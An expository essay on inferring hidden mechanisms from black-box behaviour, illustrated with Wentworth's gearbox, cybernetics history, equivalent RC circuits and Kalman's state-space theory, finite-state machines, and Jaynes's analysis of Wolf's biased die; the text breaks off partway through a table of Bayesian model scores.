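# Inferring hidden mechanisms: from models that predict an opaque system to models that explain it

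## Predicting a system and explaining it: the two kinds of model

A model is something that a person uses in place of a system to answer questions about that system. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky defined the word in roughly this way in 1965 (cited in Podnieks, 2018, *Philosophy of Modeling*). By this definition, whether a model is good depends on the questions a person uses it to answer.

People build two kinds of model of a system whose inside they can't see. A black-box model relates the system's outputs to its inputs and leaves out the inside. A built-up model derives the system's behaviour from how inner parts interact. Built-up models are also called mechanistic, open-box or gears-level models. The system's mechanism is its parts, what they do and how they are arranged, which together produce the behaviour.

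A black-box model is often enough to predict what a system will do. Explaining the system requires a model of its mechanism, and many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses. Physicists faced it when they explained the behaviour of gases by molecules that nobody could see. It arises even in artificial neural networks, where researchers can read every number inside the system and still disagree about what role those numbers play in its behaviour.

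### The gearbox

John Wentworth, a researcher who writes about modelling and abstraction, illustrates the difference with a gearbox that has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Someone records hundreds of thousands of crank and wheel rotations and holds a contest to predict the wheel's rotation. Teams train their programs on 70% of the data, and the organisers keep the rest for testing. The winning program predicts the wheel's rotation very accurately, but nobody can tell from the program whether the box contains three gears or five. More data of the same sort would not help, because a three-gear box and a five-gear box can turn the wheel in exactly the same way.

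The arithmetic of gears shows why. Where two gears mesh, their teeth pass the point of contact at the same rate, and the gears turn in opposite directions. Write N for the number of teeth on a gear and ω for its speed of rotation. Then N₁ω₁ = −N₂ω₂ for the first two gears, and likewise for each pair after them. In a row of n gears the middle ones drop out:

ωₙ = (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ × (N₁/Nₙ) × ω₁

Suppose the crank's gear has 40 teeth and the wheel's gear has 20. With three, five or seven gears in the row, the wheel turns twice for each turn of the crank, in the same direction. The number of teeth on the gears in between makes no difference.

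A plain row with an even number of gears would turn the wheel backwards, so the data exclude it. If the gears form a plain row, the data also fix the ratio N₁/Nₙ at exactly 2. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, so the ratio is identifiable here but the number of gears is not. Two models are observationally equivalent if they predict the same results for every measurement of a stated kind, as the three-gear and five-gear models do for measurements of rotation.

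Wentworth gives another example of inferring what is inside the box from its behaviour. A heavy flywheel in the box would make the wheel's motion depend on how the crank was turning a moment earlier. If the crank's present rotation is enough to predict the wheel's motion, then the box probably has no flywheel, only a small one, or one that isn't connected to the wheel.

His test for a built-up model is whether somebody could still refute it by opening the box, even if it predicted all of the system's outward behaviour correctly. Opening the box could refute "There are three gears in there", but it could not refute the program that won the contest, which implies only that whatever is inside produces the observed rotations.

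This test is easy to misapply because the winning program has plenty of inner structure that nobody claims is in the gearbox. The psychologist Kenneth Craik made a related point in 1943 about Kelvin's tide predictor, in a passage that Podnieks quotes at length. The machine uses pulleys and levers to add up oscillations of various frequencies and reproduce the level of the tide at a given place. Craik thought it a perfectly good model even though it looks nothing like a tide. Someone who uses it may well believe that the tide really is a sum of oscillations, which is a claim about the sea, without believing that the sea contains anything like pulleys and levers.

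### Closed boxes and open boxes

The term "black box" is older than Wentworth's "gears". Vitold Belevitch's history of circuit theory dates the term to 1921, according to *Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding*, a paper on machine learning in cosmology. Engineers then used it for circuits with two pairs of external terminals. It passed from engineering into cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals.

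The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, two founders of cybernetics, described what they called a closed-box problem in *The Role of Models in Science* (1945). In such a problem, the investigator has access only to a fixed set of inputs and outputs. Shalizi, in *Opening a Closed Box*, counts the 1945 paper among the earliest deliberate accounts of how and why scientists use models. Different physical structures can give the same output for the same input, and if each were in its own closed box, nobody could tell them apart without adding a new input or output. Rosenblueth and Wiener held that all scientific problems begin as closed boxes and that science progresses by opening them gradually, one variable after another. They did not expect this process to end, and described partial models as "the only means developed by science for understanding the universe"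 (quoted in Podnieks).

In the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), Wiener later described how to build a device that imitates a black box. The black box is an electrical device that does something definite to its input signal by unknown means. The experimenter also sets up a number of "white boxes", which are circuits built to a known plan. The experimenter feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and a white box, multiplies their outputs and averages the product over time. The average gives the share of that white box needed in the imitation. Once all the white boxes are combined in the right shares, the assembly does whatever the black box does, although its internal structure, in Wiener's words, "may be vastly different". The experimenter then knows every component of the imitation but has still learnt nothing about the components of the black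 box.

The physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge turned the outside view into a mathematical theory. Bunge (1963), in *A General Black Box Theory*, separated three problems:

- Prediction: given the kind of box and the input, find the output.
- Inverse prediction: given the kind of box and the output, find the input.
- Explanation: given the input and the output, find the kind of box.

Predicting a system's output generally has a unique solution, but inferring its input or its mechanism may not. If a box squares any number put into it, an input of 3 gives 9, but an output of 9 could have come from 3 or −3. Someone who knows only that 3 went in and 9 came out can't tell what the box does, because squaring, tripling and adding six all fit.

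A second observation helps with that last problem. If 2 goes in and 4 comes out, tripling and adding six are both wrong. But suppose that after many observations everyone agrees that the box squares positive whole numbers. It could do this by multiplying the input by itself, or by adding up the first n odd numbers, where n is the input (for 3, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9). Knowing the rule therefore doesn't tell them what parts are inside the box.

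Bunge presented his theory as applicable to any system that interacts with its surroundings, whether physical, biological or social. In the same abstract, he called it "superficial" because it ignores both the structure of the box and the nature of the signals. He wrote that he built it to show the capabilities and limits of a purely external approach.

### From a regularity to a mechanism

Going from a black-box model to a built-up one means positing inner parts from which the black-box law follows. The name for this here is conversion. For the gearbox it goes like this:

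1. State the regularity. The wheel turns twice for each turn of the crank, in the same direction.
2. Posit inner parts, say a row of three gears with 40, 30 and 20 teeth.
3. Derive the regularity from the parts. The ratio is 40/20 = 2, and the two reversals of direction cancel.
4. Derive something that the black-box model does not contain. The middle gear must turn against the crank, at 40/30 or one and a third times its speed. If somebody takes that gear out, the crank will still turn but the wheel will stop.
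5. Test it, by drilling a hole and looking in, or by taking out the gear.

Schoolteachers give pupils the same exercise with "mystery boxes". *Higgs in a box* (2022) describes several designs, including a closed shoebox with everyday objects inside, a tube with strings that connect out of sight, and a box that water flows through. Pupils usually come up with a first model quickly. They then derive predictions from it, compare these with what the box does, and repeat the process if necessary.

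That first model comes quickly because steps 1 to 3 are not very demanding. There is always another model that passes them. Take any built-up model that fits the data and add two parts that cancel each other out, such as a pair of gears that doubles the speed followed by a pair that halves it again. The enlarged model fits exactly as well as the old one. Add another such set and there is a third model, and nothing ever stops the process. So if one mechanism fits, infinitely many do. (Electrical circuits allow an exact proof of non-uniqueness, without any obviously idle parts.)

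The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby reached a similar conclusion in 1956. According to *The Black Box*, an online summary of his chapter on the subject, he drew on Claude Shannon's result that indefinitely many networks of relays (electrically operated switches) can produce any given behaviour. On Ashby's account, someone who has studied a box completely from outside knows it only "up to an isomorphism", meaning that they know the pattern of relations but not the things related. A photographic negative and its print have the same pattern in this sense, although one is dark where the other is light.

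Since fitting the data can't pick out one mechanism, something else has to. There are two obvious candidates.

One is fit with background knowledge, meaning what is already well established about similar systems and materials. This is meant to exclude mechanisms that fit the data but that nobody has good reason to expect. For example, a hamster trained to push the wheel round twice for every turn of the crank would account for the rotations, but people who know how factories make gearboxes would quickly dismiss that explanation. They would also doubt the gears that double the speed and then halve it, because manufacturers rarely pay for parts that do nothing.

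The other requirement is testability. A testable mechanism implies a result, beyond the data it was made to fit, that could turn out to be false. This requirement is meant to exclude mechanisms that their defenders can adjust to survive any finding, such as a fourth gear that they say disappears whenever someone lifts the lid. The test may use side evidence, which is evidence about the inside that does not come from the input-output data behind the model, such as the box's weight or the noise it makes. Or the test may be an intervention, which means deliberately changing one part or condition to see what else changes, for example by taking out the middle gear.

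Neither constraint guarantees the right model. Background knowledge may be mistaken, or may come from systems that are less similar than they look. Testability rules out evasive hypotheses, but the three-gear and five-gear models are both testable, so someone has to run the test to decide between them.

Sometimes the two constraints only work together. Real gears mesh with a little slack, so when the crank changes direction, the wheel pauses before it follows. Five gears in a row mesh in four places and three gears in only two, so five gears of the same make should give a longer pause. An experimenter can measure the pause without opening anything, but it is a clue to the number of gears only if the experimenter already knows how much slack such gears normally have. Without that knowledge, three loose gears would explain the pause as well as five tight ones.

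### What black-box models do well

Black-box models are still valuable. They don't rely on a guess about a system's inner workings, so a wrong guess can't make them less accurate. The same methods work on almost any system. Some scientists and philosophers have also praised theories of this type, such as thermodynamics, for avoiding dubious hidden entities. When conditions stay the same and data is plentiful, black-box models can predict extremely well. Wentworth, who generally prefers models with gears, concedes this and gives the example of Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that no real computer could run in full. Its predictions become as good as possible in the long run, using no information about the inside of the system.

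Conditions do not always stay the same, though, and sometimes collecting data changes them. *The Black Box* gives the example of an animal that learns. After the first trial the animal is no longer untrained, and no input can return it to that state. A psychologist who wants to repeat the experiment has to use a new animal, and is then studying the species rather than the individual.

Wentworth compares built-up models to capital investments because they take more work at the start but keep saving work afterwards. The usual way to solve a maze, for example, is to try a path, back up at each dead end and try again, which works well enough and requires no understanding of the maze. A more patient solver might look for an unbroken chain of walls with a single gap in it. Every shortest path then either stays on one side of the chain or goes through the gap. For a single trip, looking for the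 chain is probably a waste of time, since it could easily take as long as solving the maze. Over a hundred trips with different starting points and destinations, it saves many times more work than it takes.

An explanatory model is also more useful when something breaks. In the discussion under *Anatomy of a Gear*, Wentworth supposes that a hammer smashes the middle gear of a five-gear box. Most of the built-up model remains correct, since the crank still drives the two gears on its side and the other two still move with the wheel. The contest-winning program has to be rebuilt from new data because nothing in it corresponds to the broken gear.

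Dividing one box in a model into two can take more work than it is worth. The modeller has to check that the division is right and that the two halves don't affect each other through some channel the model omits. If they do, the model's predictions about what a hammer would do to the system will be wrong.

Some of Wentworth's readers thought he had oversimplified the trade-off. One pointed out that nobody designs a calculator by trying random assemblies of transistors, so understanding sometimes takes less effort from the very beginning. Wentworth agreed in principle but replied that the two approaches compete more often than people expect. Chip designers do use automatic optimisers on arithmetic circuits, starting from a design that somebody arrived at by understanding the problem. Another reader objected that trial-and-error methods such as genetic algorithms can be very inventive. Wentworth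 replied that they can be, but only in adjusting the parameters someone has given them, and that they cannot discover a parameter nobody had noticed.

### Where the opening stops

Each gear in the three-gear model is itself a black box. The model leaves out the crystals in the steel, and including them would not improve it. In *Anatomy of a Gear*, Wentworth uses the flow of information to explain why people stop at gears and not at atoms. Describing the motion of a gear's n atoms takes 3n numbers, but almost none of that information affects the rest of the gearbox. The rest of the gearbox is affected by the atoms' average motion, which can be described by one number, the gear's speed of rotation. On this view, a good part for a built-up model is a chunk of the system for which a few numbers sum up everything that affects the other chunks.

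Electrical engineers deliberately make such parts. They design a resistor so that anyone using it needs to know only its resistance and the current through it, not whether it is upside down or slightly warm. Wentworth's counterexample is a blacksmith working before metal came in standard grades. Iron from different suppliers behaved differently, and the smith had to know how each supplier made it or put up with uneven results, so "the iron supplier" would be a bad part in a model of that economy.

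Where to stop breaking a system into parts also depends on the question. Speed of rotation is enough to predict the wheel's motion, but it doesn't help predict the sound a gear makes when someone hits it. One commenter said an engineer designing novel gears for a rocket engine would certainly model the stresses inside each gear, and suggested that the real question is which lowest-level part the modeller "can get away with".

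Wentworth holds that black-box and built-up models differ in kind, not just in degree, even if every built-up model is ultimately made of black boxes. A model with no inner structure could apply to anything with the right inputs and outputs. Once the modeller makes even one division inside the box, the model applies only to systems that divide in the same way, so its structure needs checking. The modeller can add more gears later, but in Wentworth's view the first division already changes the kind of model. He also thinks that a model's top level determines its kind, so someone who averages the forecasts of several built-up models without knowing how they fit together has a black-box model.

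Several of his readers preferred a scale to a yes-or-no definition. One argued that an equation that correctly describes a wheel's behavior under many settings has more gears in it than a note of the best setting, even though the physics behind the equation remains a black box. Another objected that nearly every model short of a look-up table assumes something about its subject, so a yes-or-no definition would count almost everything as built-up, and people would go back to asking how built-up it was. The scale has an older precedent. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) recounts that the philosopher of science N. R. Hanson described theories as passing from a black-box stage, through a "gray box" stage in which some of the structure is visible, to a "glass box".

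The two sides are mostly answering different questions. One is whether anybody could refute a model by opening the box, which has a yes-or-no answer. Wentworth is right that covering many settings isn't enough to make the equation for the wheel refutable in this way. It has to include a claim about what is inside. The other question is how much a model claims about the inside, which is a matter of degree, and his readers are right that this is usually what people want to know. "Two halves joined by a shaft" and "five gears with 40, 30, 25, 30 and 20 teeth" are both built-up models of the gearbox, but the five-gear model is useful for far more repairs and can be wrong in far more ways.

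## Three electrical circuits that no outside measurement can tell apart

Adding gears that cancel each other out is an easy way to make rival models, but a critic can fairly object that nobody would take such rivals seriously. Electrical circuits provide better ones. Suppose a sealed box with two wires sticking out contains two resistors and two capacitors. At least three ways of joining four such parts give the same voltage for every current that could be sent through the wires, and none of the three circuits contains an idle part.

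### Impedance

A resistor can be described from outside by its resistance R, in ohms, which is the voltage across it divided by the current through it. A capacitor stores charge. The current through it is its capacitance C, in farads, times the rate at which the voltage across it changes, so no fixed number of ohms describes it.

Engineers avoid this difficulty by considering voltages and currents that vary in time as eˢᵗ. The rate of change of eˢᵗ is s times eˢᵗ, so if the voltage across a capacitor is eˢᵗ, the current is Cs times eˢᵗ. The ratio of voltage to current is called the impedance, Z(s), which for a capacitor is 1/(Cs). A resistor's impedance is R at every s, while a capacitor's falls as s rises, because fast-changing currents pass through a capacitor more easily than slow ones.

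A positive s describes a growing signal, and an imaginary s describes alternating current at some frequency. Engineers can build practically any signal by adding such pieces together, so anyone who knows Z(s) for every s can calculate the voltage for any current, as long as the capacitors start empty. This makes Z(s) a complete black-box model for this kind of box.

Two rules are enough to find the impedance of each circuit below. Impedances add when parts are connected one after the other (in series), and the reciprocals of the impedances add when parts are connected side by side (in parallel).

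### One impedance, three circuits

Suppose that measurements on the sealed box give

Z(s) = (s + 1)(s + 3) / (s(s + 2))

Finding a circuit that matches this formula is what Bunge called the explanation problem. The textbook chapter *Synthesis of analogue circuits* solves it with methods that Ronald Foster and Wilhelm Cauer proposed in the 1920s.

One of Foster's methods splits the formula into simple fractions:

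Z(s) = 1 + (3/2)/s + (1/2)/(s + 2)

Impedances in series add, so each term can be a separate part of a chain. The 1 is a 1-ohm resistor. The next term equals 1/((2/3)s), a capacitor of 2/3 farad. The last equals 1/(2s + 4), a 2-farad capacitor in parallel with a 1/4-ohm resistor. This circuit is the first Foster form, called "the chain" from here on.

Cauer's method is repeated division with a remainder. Dividing the top of the formula by the bottom gives 1, with (2s + 3)/(s² + 2s) left over. The 1 is again a 1-ohm resistor in series. Turn the remainder upside down and divide again:

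(s² + 2s)/(2s + 3) = s/2 + (s/2)/(2s + 3)

The s/2 term is a 1/2-farad capacitor connected directly to the other wire. Inverting the new remainder gives 4 + 6/s, which is a 4-ohm resistor followed by a 1/6-farad capacitor. This circuit, the first Cauer form, is "the ladder". All the current enters through the 1-ohm resistor, then divides between the 1/2-farad capacitor and the path through the other two parts.

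Foster's other method splits the reciprocal of Z(s) instead:

1/Z(s) = (s/2)/(s + 1) + (s/2)/(s + 3)

The reciprocals of impedances add for parts in parallel, so this is a circuit with two parallel branches, called "the fork". Each branch has a 2 ohm resistor in series with a capacitor, which is 1/2 farad in one branch (impedance 2 + 2/s) and 1/6 farad in the other (impedance 2 + 6/s).

The formula gives (2 × 4)/(1 × 3) = 8/3 ohms at s = 1, and all three circuits agree:

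| Circuit | Impedance at s = 1 |
|---|---|
| Chain | 1 + 3/2 + 1/6 = 8/3 |
| Ladder | 1 + 1/(1/2 + 1/(4 + 6)) = 1 + 5/3 = 8/3 |
| Fork | 1/(1/4 + 1/8) = 8/3 |

The three circuits agree at every value of s, not just one, because the formulas that describe them are algebraically the same.

When a steady current of 1 ampere flows into the uncharged box, the voltage jumps to 1 volt and then climbs, settling to a rate of 1.5 volts per second. In the chain, the jump is the voltage across the 1-ohm resistor, and the steady climb comes from the 2/3-farad capacitor charging. The fork has neither component, but two 2-ohm resistors in parallel amount to 1 ohm, and capacitors of 1/2 and 1/6 farad in parallel amount to 2/3 farad.

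The chapter also derives a fourth circuit, the second Cauer form, a ladder with the capacitors and resistors swapped. Its parts are 2/3 farad, 5/4 ohms, 2/25 farad and 5 ohms. Teodorescu (2017), in *Foster and Cauter Synthesis Used in Designing One-Ports RC*, derived the same four forms for the impedance (s + 2)(s + 4)/((s + 1)(s + 3)), scaled the parts to practical sizes because a 2-farad capacitor is enormous, and simulated all four circuits. Their frequency curves were identical, although the largest resistor was 1,500 ohms in one circuit and 14,667 ohms in another. A simulation with ideal parts can only confirm the algebra. Real resistors and capacitors never exactly match their labels, so four physical circuits would differ slightly, but the differences would reflect errors in the parts as much as the layout.

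### Counting parts

The chain, the ladder and the fork each have two resistors and two capacitors, so we cannot choose between them by picking the simplest circuit if "simplest" means fewest parts.

Hughes's *On Connections between the Cauchy Index, the Sylvester Matrix, Continued Fraction Expansions* cites a basic theorem that a circuit made of ordinary passive parts has at least as many capacitors and inductors (coils), counted together, as the degree of its impedance. For a box with two wires, the degree is the highest power of s left in the impedance formula after cancelling. The degree here is 2, so a circuit with one capacitor and no inductors could not match the measurements. All three rivals already have as few capacitors as the theorem allows.

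Other measures of simplicity break the tie, but they favor different circuits. The resistances add up to 1.25 ohms in the chain, 5 in the ladder and 4 in the fork. The capacitances add up to 8/3 farads in the chain and 2/3 in each of the others. The fork needs the fewest different components because it has two identical resistors. Minimizing resistance favors the chain, minimizing capacitance rules it out, and the measurements give no reason to prefer either criterion.

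Engineers choose between such circuits on physical grounds. They use the same mathematics for heat, with thermal resistances and heat capacities in place of electrical resistances and capacitances. PyRth's *de Boor–Golub Algorithm*, a page of software documentation, describes one of several methods for converting a Foster network of this kind into a Cauer ladder with the same impedance. Engineers prefer the ladder because each of its capacitors can represent a slab of metal, which stores heat according to its own temperature. A capacitor in the middle of the Foster network would have to store heat according to the difference in temperature between two places, which no slab of metal does.

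### Cutting a part

An intervention can distinguish the circuits when counting cannot. If either resistor in the fork is cut, the other branch still conducts, but cutting the ladder's 1-ohm resistor stops all current through the box because all of it has to pass through that resistor. The table gives the impedance that remains after each possible cut.

| Circuit | Cut a resistor | Cut a capacitor |
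|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 ohm: dead; 1/4 ohm: 1 + 2/s | 2/3 farad: dead; 2 farads: 5/4 + 3/(2s) |
| Ladder | 1 ohm: dead; 4 ohms: 1 + 2/s | 1/2 farad: 5 + 6/s; 1/6 farad: 1 + 2/s |
| Fork | 2 + 2/s or 2 + 6/s, depending on the branch | the same two results |

Cutting resistors identifies the fork but doesn't distinguish the chain from the ladder. In both, cutting one resistor stops all current, and cutting the other leaves an impedance of exactly 1 + 2/s. Telling them apart requires cutting a capacitor as well. All the chain's current passes through its 2/3-farad capacitor, so cutting that one stops the current, whereas the ladder still conducts after either of its capacitors is cut.

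Warming the whole box would change the inside but reveal nothing about the circuit's layout. Suppose the heat doubles every resistance and leaves the capacitors unchanged. The impedance of all three circuits then becomes 2Z(2s), which is 3.75 ohms at s = 1.

Opening the lid and tracing the wires would also show which of the three circuits it is. Seeing inside a system is not always enough to explain it, though, since thousands of different explanations fit some small neural networks.

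### Kalman's general result

The three circuits are a special case of something that holds for every system with linear equations. The engineer Rudolf Kalman worked it out in the early 1960s, when control theorists had two ways of describing the same equipment and were confused about how these were related. One way gave only the relation between inputs and outputs, as Z(s) does. The other, in a notation that is now common, was a pair of equations:

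x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx + Du

Here u is the input, y is the output and x is the state, a list of numbers describing the inside of the system at one moment. The symbol x′ means the rate of change of x, and A, B, C and D are tables of fixed numbers (matrices). In the sealed box, u is the current, y is the voltage between the wires and x lists the voltages across the two capacitors.

We can also describe the inside by Tx instead of x, where T is any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect can be undone. The equations keep the same form, but A becomes TAT⁻¹, B becomes TB, C becomes CT⁻¹ and D stays the same. Every T cancels with a T⁻¹ when we calculate the output from the input. Since there are infinitely many invertible matrices, there are infinitely many descriptions of the inside with exactly the same behaviour.

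When the chain's capacitors are at x₁ and x₂ volts, the ladder's are at x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − 3x₂, and the fork's are at x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂. For example, when the chain's capacitors are at 3 volts and 1 volt, the ladder's are at 4 and 0 and the fork's are at 2 and 6. If no current is entering the box at that moment, the voltage between the wires is 4 volts in all three circuits.

Outside measurements can't even determine whether the inner parts affect one another. When the experimenter controls the current, neither of the chain's capacitor voltages affects the other, but in the ladder, charge flows from one capacitor to the other through the 4-ohm resistor.

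The three circuits are different mechanisms. The voltages in the chain and the ladder are voltages across actual capacitors, and someone who took the lid off and used a voltmeter would get different readings. In other cases, T often changes only the description, as converting miles to kilometres does. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, insisted that the state is an abstract quantity that nobody can measure directly. Also, not every T leads to a circuit that an engineer could build from resistors and capacitors. Kalman (1964), in *On a New Characterization of Linear Passive Systems*, pointed out that any set of the matrices can serve as a program for an analogue computer, but only some of them describe a network of passive parts.

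Kalman also proved that the input-output behaviour of a linear system identifies only the part that the inputs can affect and that in turn affects the outputs. If the equations don't change with time, this behaviour determines that part up to the choice of T. It doesn't constrain anything else in the box, so a modeller can add parts that never affect the output, just as they could add gears that cancel out.

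Hidden parts of this sort can be ordinary components. One of Kalman's examples is a box with two branches in parallel, one with a 1-ohm resistor and a coil in series, the other with a 1-ohm resistor and a capacitor in series. If the coil's inductance in henries equals the capacitor's capacitance in farads, the box's impedance is exactly 1 ohm at every s. If the box starts at rest, it behaves from outside like a single 1-ohm resistor. Otherwise, a fading extra current may reveal the other parts.

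A more worrying example is a system with four inner variables. Its output after a sharp pulse decays as e⁻ᵗ, but the input can also set off an inner variable that grows as e²ᵗ and never affects the output. Anyone judging by the output alone would wrongly call the system stable. Gilbert (1963) blamed numerous inaccurate stability analyses on omitting such variables.

Designers sometimes include such extra parts on purpose. Kalman's 1964 paper mentions two established network design methods, the Darlington and Bott–Duffin procedures, which introduce internal behaviour that the impedance does not reveal. He accepted that some kinds of design may need it. Someone who always assumed the smallest possible circuit inside would wrongly describe a box designed this way, however good the measurements were.

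### Sealed machines with a finite number of states

The same problem arises for machines that move in steps, such as switches and digital computers. In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore studied such machines with a finite number of states. An input moves the machine from one state to another, and the output depends on the state.

A sealed box has one button and one lamp. The lamp starts off, each press switches it on or off, and the experimenter sees this pattern hold for a thousand presses. A machine with two states would do this. So would a machine with 1,001 states that counts the presses and leaves the lamp off for good after the thousandth. More presses wouldn't help, because a larger machine could count those too and change its behavior only after the last one. Moore showed that, for this reason, no finite experiment can identify a sealed machine unless the experimenter knows an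 upper limit on its number of states.

If the experimenter knows that the box has at most ten states, ten presses are enough to show whether the lamp will always alternate. Ten presses give eleven readings, counting the one before the first press, so at least two readings must come from the same state. If the lamp has alternated throughout, those two readings are an even number of presses apart. The machine can then only repeat the loop between them, so the lamp will alternate forever.

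This establishes how the box behaves, but not what is in it. A rotary switch with four positions, off, on, off and on, behaves exactly like the two-state machine. To get a single answer, the experimenter has to add a rule that merges any states that no sequence of inputs could distinguish. Merging the two "off" positions and the two "on" positions leaves two states. Moore proved that if machines can get from any state to any other, and no experiment can distinguish them, they all reduce to the same smallest machine, apart from the names of the states. Kalman quoted this theorem and remarked that it concerned the same abstract facts as his own.

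The rule about merging comes from the experimenter, though, and the box could easily contain a four-position switch. The smallest machine is the best summary of the box's behaviour, but pressing the button can't show whether it has the same number of states as the box.

### What the unique answer leaves out

Even if it has the right number of states, Moore's answer gives only the number of states, the state that follows each one after each input, and the output in each state. The two states of the lamp box could physically be two positions of a ratchet, two conditions of a transistor circuit, or what a person sitting inside with a torch remembers.

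Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, made this exact. Two machines are isomorphic if somebody can turn the full table of one machine's behaviour into the other's by renaming its inputs and states, one for one. His best example is a pair of devices. In one, the experimenter turns an axle, which pulls through a spring on a heavy wheel that dips into a trough of liquid, and a dial shows how far the wheel has turned. In the other, the experimenter sets a voltage across a coil, a resistor and a capacitor in series, and a meter adds up the current that has passed. Both obey an equation of the form

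az″ + bz′ + cz = w

where w is the input, z is the output, and z′ and z″ are the output's rate of change and the rate of change of that rate. The wheel's inertia plays the same role as the coil, the drag of the liquid the same role as the resistor, and the spring the same role as the capacitor. With the sizes suitably matched, and with covers over the middle of both devices, no number of tests on the dials would distinguish them. Engineers take advantage of this when they build an electrical model of a machine that is too heavy to test or doesn't exist yet.

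A list of states does not reveal the number of parts either, as Ashby noted. Four states could belong to one dial with four positions or to two separate switches with two positions each. A description by separate variables includes a diagram of which variable acts directly on which. Renaming the variables leaves this diagram intact, but mixing them changes it. Ashby gives a system in which x and y act on each other, then describes it by x − y and x + y, which are independent of each other. The chain and the ladder differ in a similar way. For a real object, the diagram also depends on what the investigator measures. Someone tracing currents in a radio would find different connections from someone tracing mechanical support, because an insulator joins two parts firmly while keeping them electrically separate.

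Ashby added that an isomorphism may hold only over a certain range. The spring and the capacitor match under gentle use, but they don't fail in the same way, so an experimenter willing to damage the devices can get evidence that ordinary tests would never produce.

All these limits apply to someone who knows nothing about the box beforehand. Ashby's example is a box that has just fallen from a flying saucer. He thought that throwing dice to decide which switch to try next was as defensible as any other method for such a box, because there are no facts yet to justify a better one. But he noted that people who investigate machines, animals or nerves have often dealt with boxes of the same class before, and may be able to use that experience to explore the new one more efficiently.

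## A biased die and a tyre gauge: using what is already known

Dice are unlike Ashby's box from a flying saucer because people know a lot about how makers cut them. In the nineteenth century, the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf tossed a white die and a red die together 20,000 times and recorded every result. *Another Runner in the Night* recounts that he had already made 100,000 tosses with two dice that looked alike. The different colours let him tally each die separately.

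### The white die

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times it came up | 3,246 | 3,449 | 2,897 | 2,841 | 3,635 | 3,932 |
| Share (%) | 16.2 | 17.2 | 14.5 | 14.2 | 18.2 | 19.7 |

A fair die would show each face about 3,333 times, give or take about 53. The 6 came up almost 600 more times than that. To test all the faces together, statisticians take the difference between the actual and expected count for each face, square it, divide by the expected count and add up the results to get a total called chi-squared. A fair die gives about 5 on average, and Wolf's white die gives 271, according to *Inferring the Gibbs state of a small quantum system* (Rau, 2010). The probability that a fair die would give a misfit this large is around 10⁻⁵⁶.

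The six shares are a black-box model. They are all a gambler needs, but they don't describe the die's shape or what is wrong with it.

### Jaynes's two defects

The physicist Jaynes returned to Wolf's figures in *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima* (1989), which he wrote in 1979. He started from how people make dice and explained the bias with only two defects.

The first comes from cutting the cube. A maker can fairly easily make two of the dimensions match, but the last cut tends to leave the third slightly different. That should give one pair of opposite faces a different frequency from the other four faces. In Wolf's data, that pair is 3 and 4.

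The second comes from the pips. The maker digs them out of the ivory, so the 6 face loses the most material and the 1 face, opposite it, loses the least. This moves the centre of mass towards the 1. The heavier side tends to end up underneath, which leaves the 6 on top. The same effect should favour 5 over 2 less strongly, and 4 over 3 very slightly, because those pairs differ by three pips and one pip, while 6 and 1 differ by five.

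Each defect needs one free quantity for its strength. Jaynes used the most even spread of probability that has the right average for each defect, which gives face i the probability

pᵢ = exp(a(i − 3.5) + b gᵢ) / Z

where gᵢ is 1 for faces 1, 2, 5 and 6 and −2 for faces 3 and 4, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity a is the strength of the pip effect and b that of the uneven cut. With a at about 0.032 and b at about 0.072, the formula comes within half a percentage point of the observed share for every face. Chi-squared falls from 271 to 9.

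The misfit of 9 is larger than the 3 or so that chance alone should leave. Six shares that must add up to 1 leave five quantities free to vary, and the model has used two of them, leaving three. Jaynes had earlier judged the fit as if all five were still free, an argument that he later wrote "bothered me a bit". With five free quantities, chance would produce a misfit this bad about one time in ten, but with three, only about one time in forty. Rau, in *Statistical Mechanics in a Nutshell*, concludes that the two defects capture the main features of the die but that there may be another very small one.

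If somebody found the white die, they could check the first defect with a calliper, which is the kind of test Wentworth asks of a built-up model. The distance between the 3 and the 4 should be greater than the other two dimensions, which should be about equal. Wentworth's account of the analysis mistakenly has the 3-4 axis shorter. A coin has one very short axis and nearly always lands on one of the two faces at the ends of that axis, so faces that come up too rarely should be too far apart. The model doesn't predict how much too far, since the effect of a given error in length also depends on the surface and how the die is thrown.

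### Scoring a model before fitting it

A model with a separate probability for each face fits Wolf's data perfectly, so some other measure is needed to compare it with Jaynes's. Bayesian model comparison uses the probability that a model gave to the data before anybody adjusted it to fit them:

P(data | model) = ∫ P(data | θ, model) P(θ | model) dθ

θ is the model's free quantities, and the prior, P(θ | model), is how plausible each of their values was before seeing the data. The integral averages how well the model predicts the data over all those values, not just the best one. The ratio of two models' integrals, multiplied by the odds the models had at the start, gives their odds after seeing the data.

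Wentworth did this for the white die in *Wolf's Dice*, starting with two models. The first, a fair die, would produce exactly Wolf's tally with probability 6.3 × 10⁻⁷⁰. The second, a die with six unknown probabilities, would produce it with probability 3.7 × 10⁻²⁰ if every combination of those probabilities is treated as equally plausible, which is about 10⁵⁰ times higher.

The second figure comes from a model that gives the same probability to each of the roughly 2.7 × 10¹⁹ ways to divide 20,000 tosses among six faces. The model would have fitted a die that showed nothing but fours just as well. A model that can fit any result has to spread its probability across all of them, so it gives little to the one that occurred.

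Wentworth then tried models based on Jaynes's defects.

| Model of the white die | Free quantities | Probability of the tally |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 3 and 4 differ from the rest | 1 | 8.5 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| Each opposite pair has its own probability | 2 | 1.7 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| 3 and 4 differ, and 1 differs from 6 | 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| The same, and 2 also differs from 5 | 3 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
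| All six faces free | 5 | 3.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |

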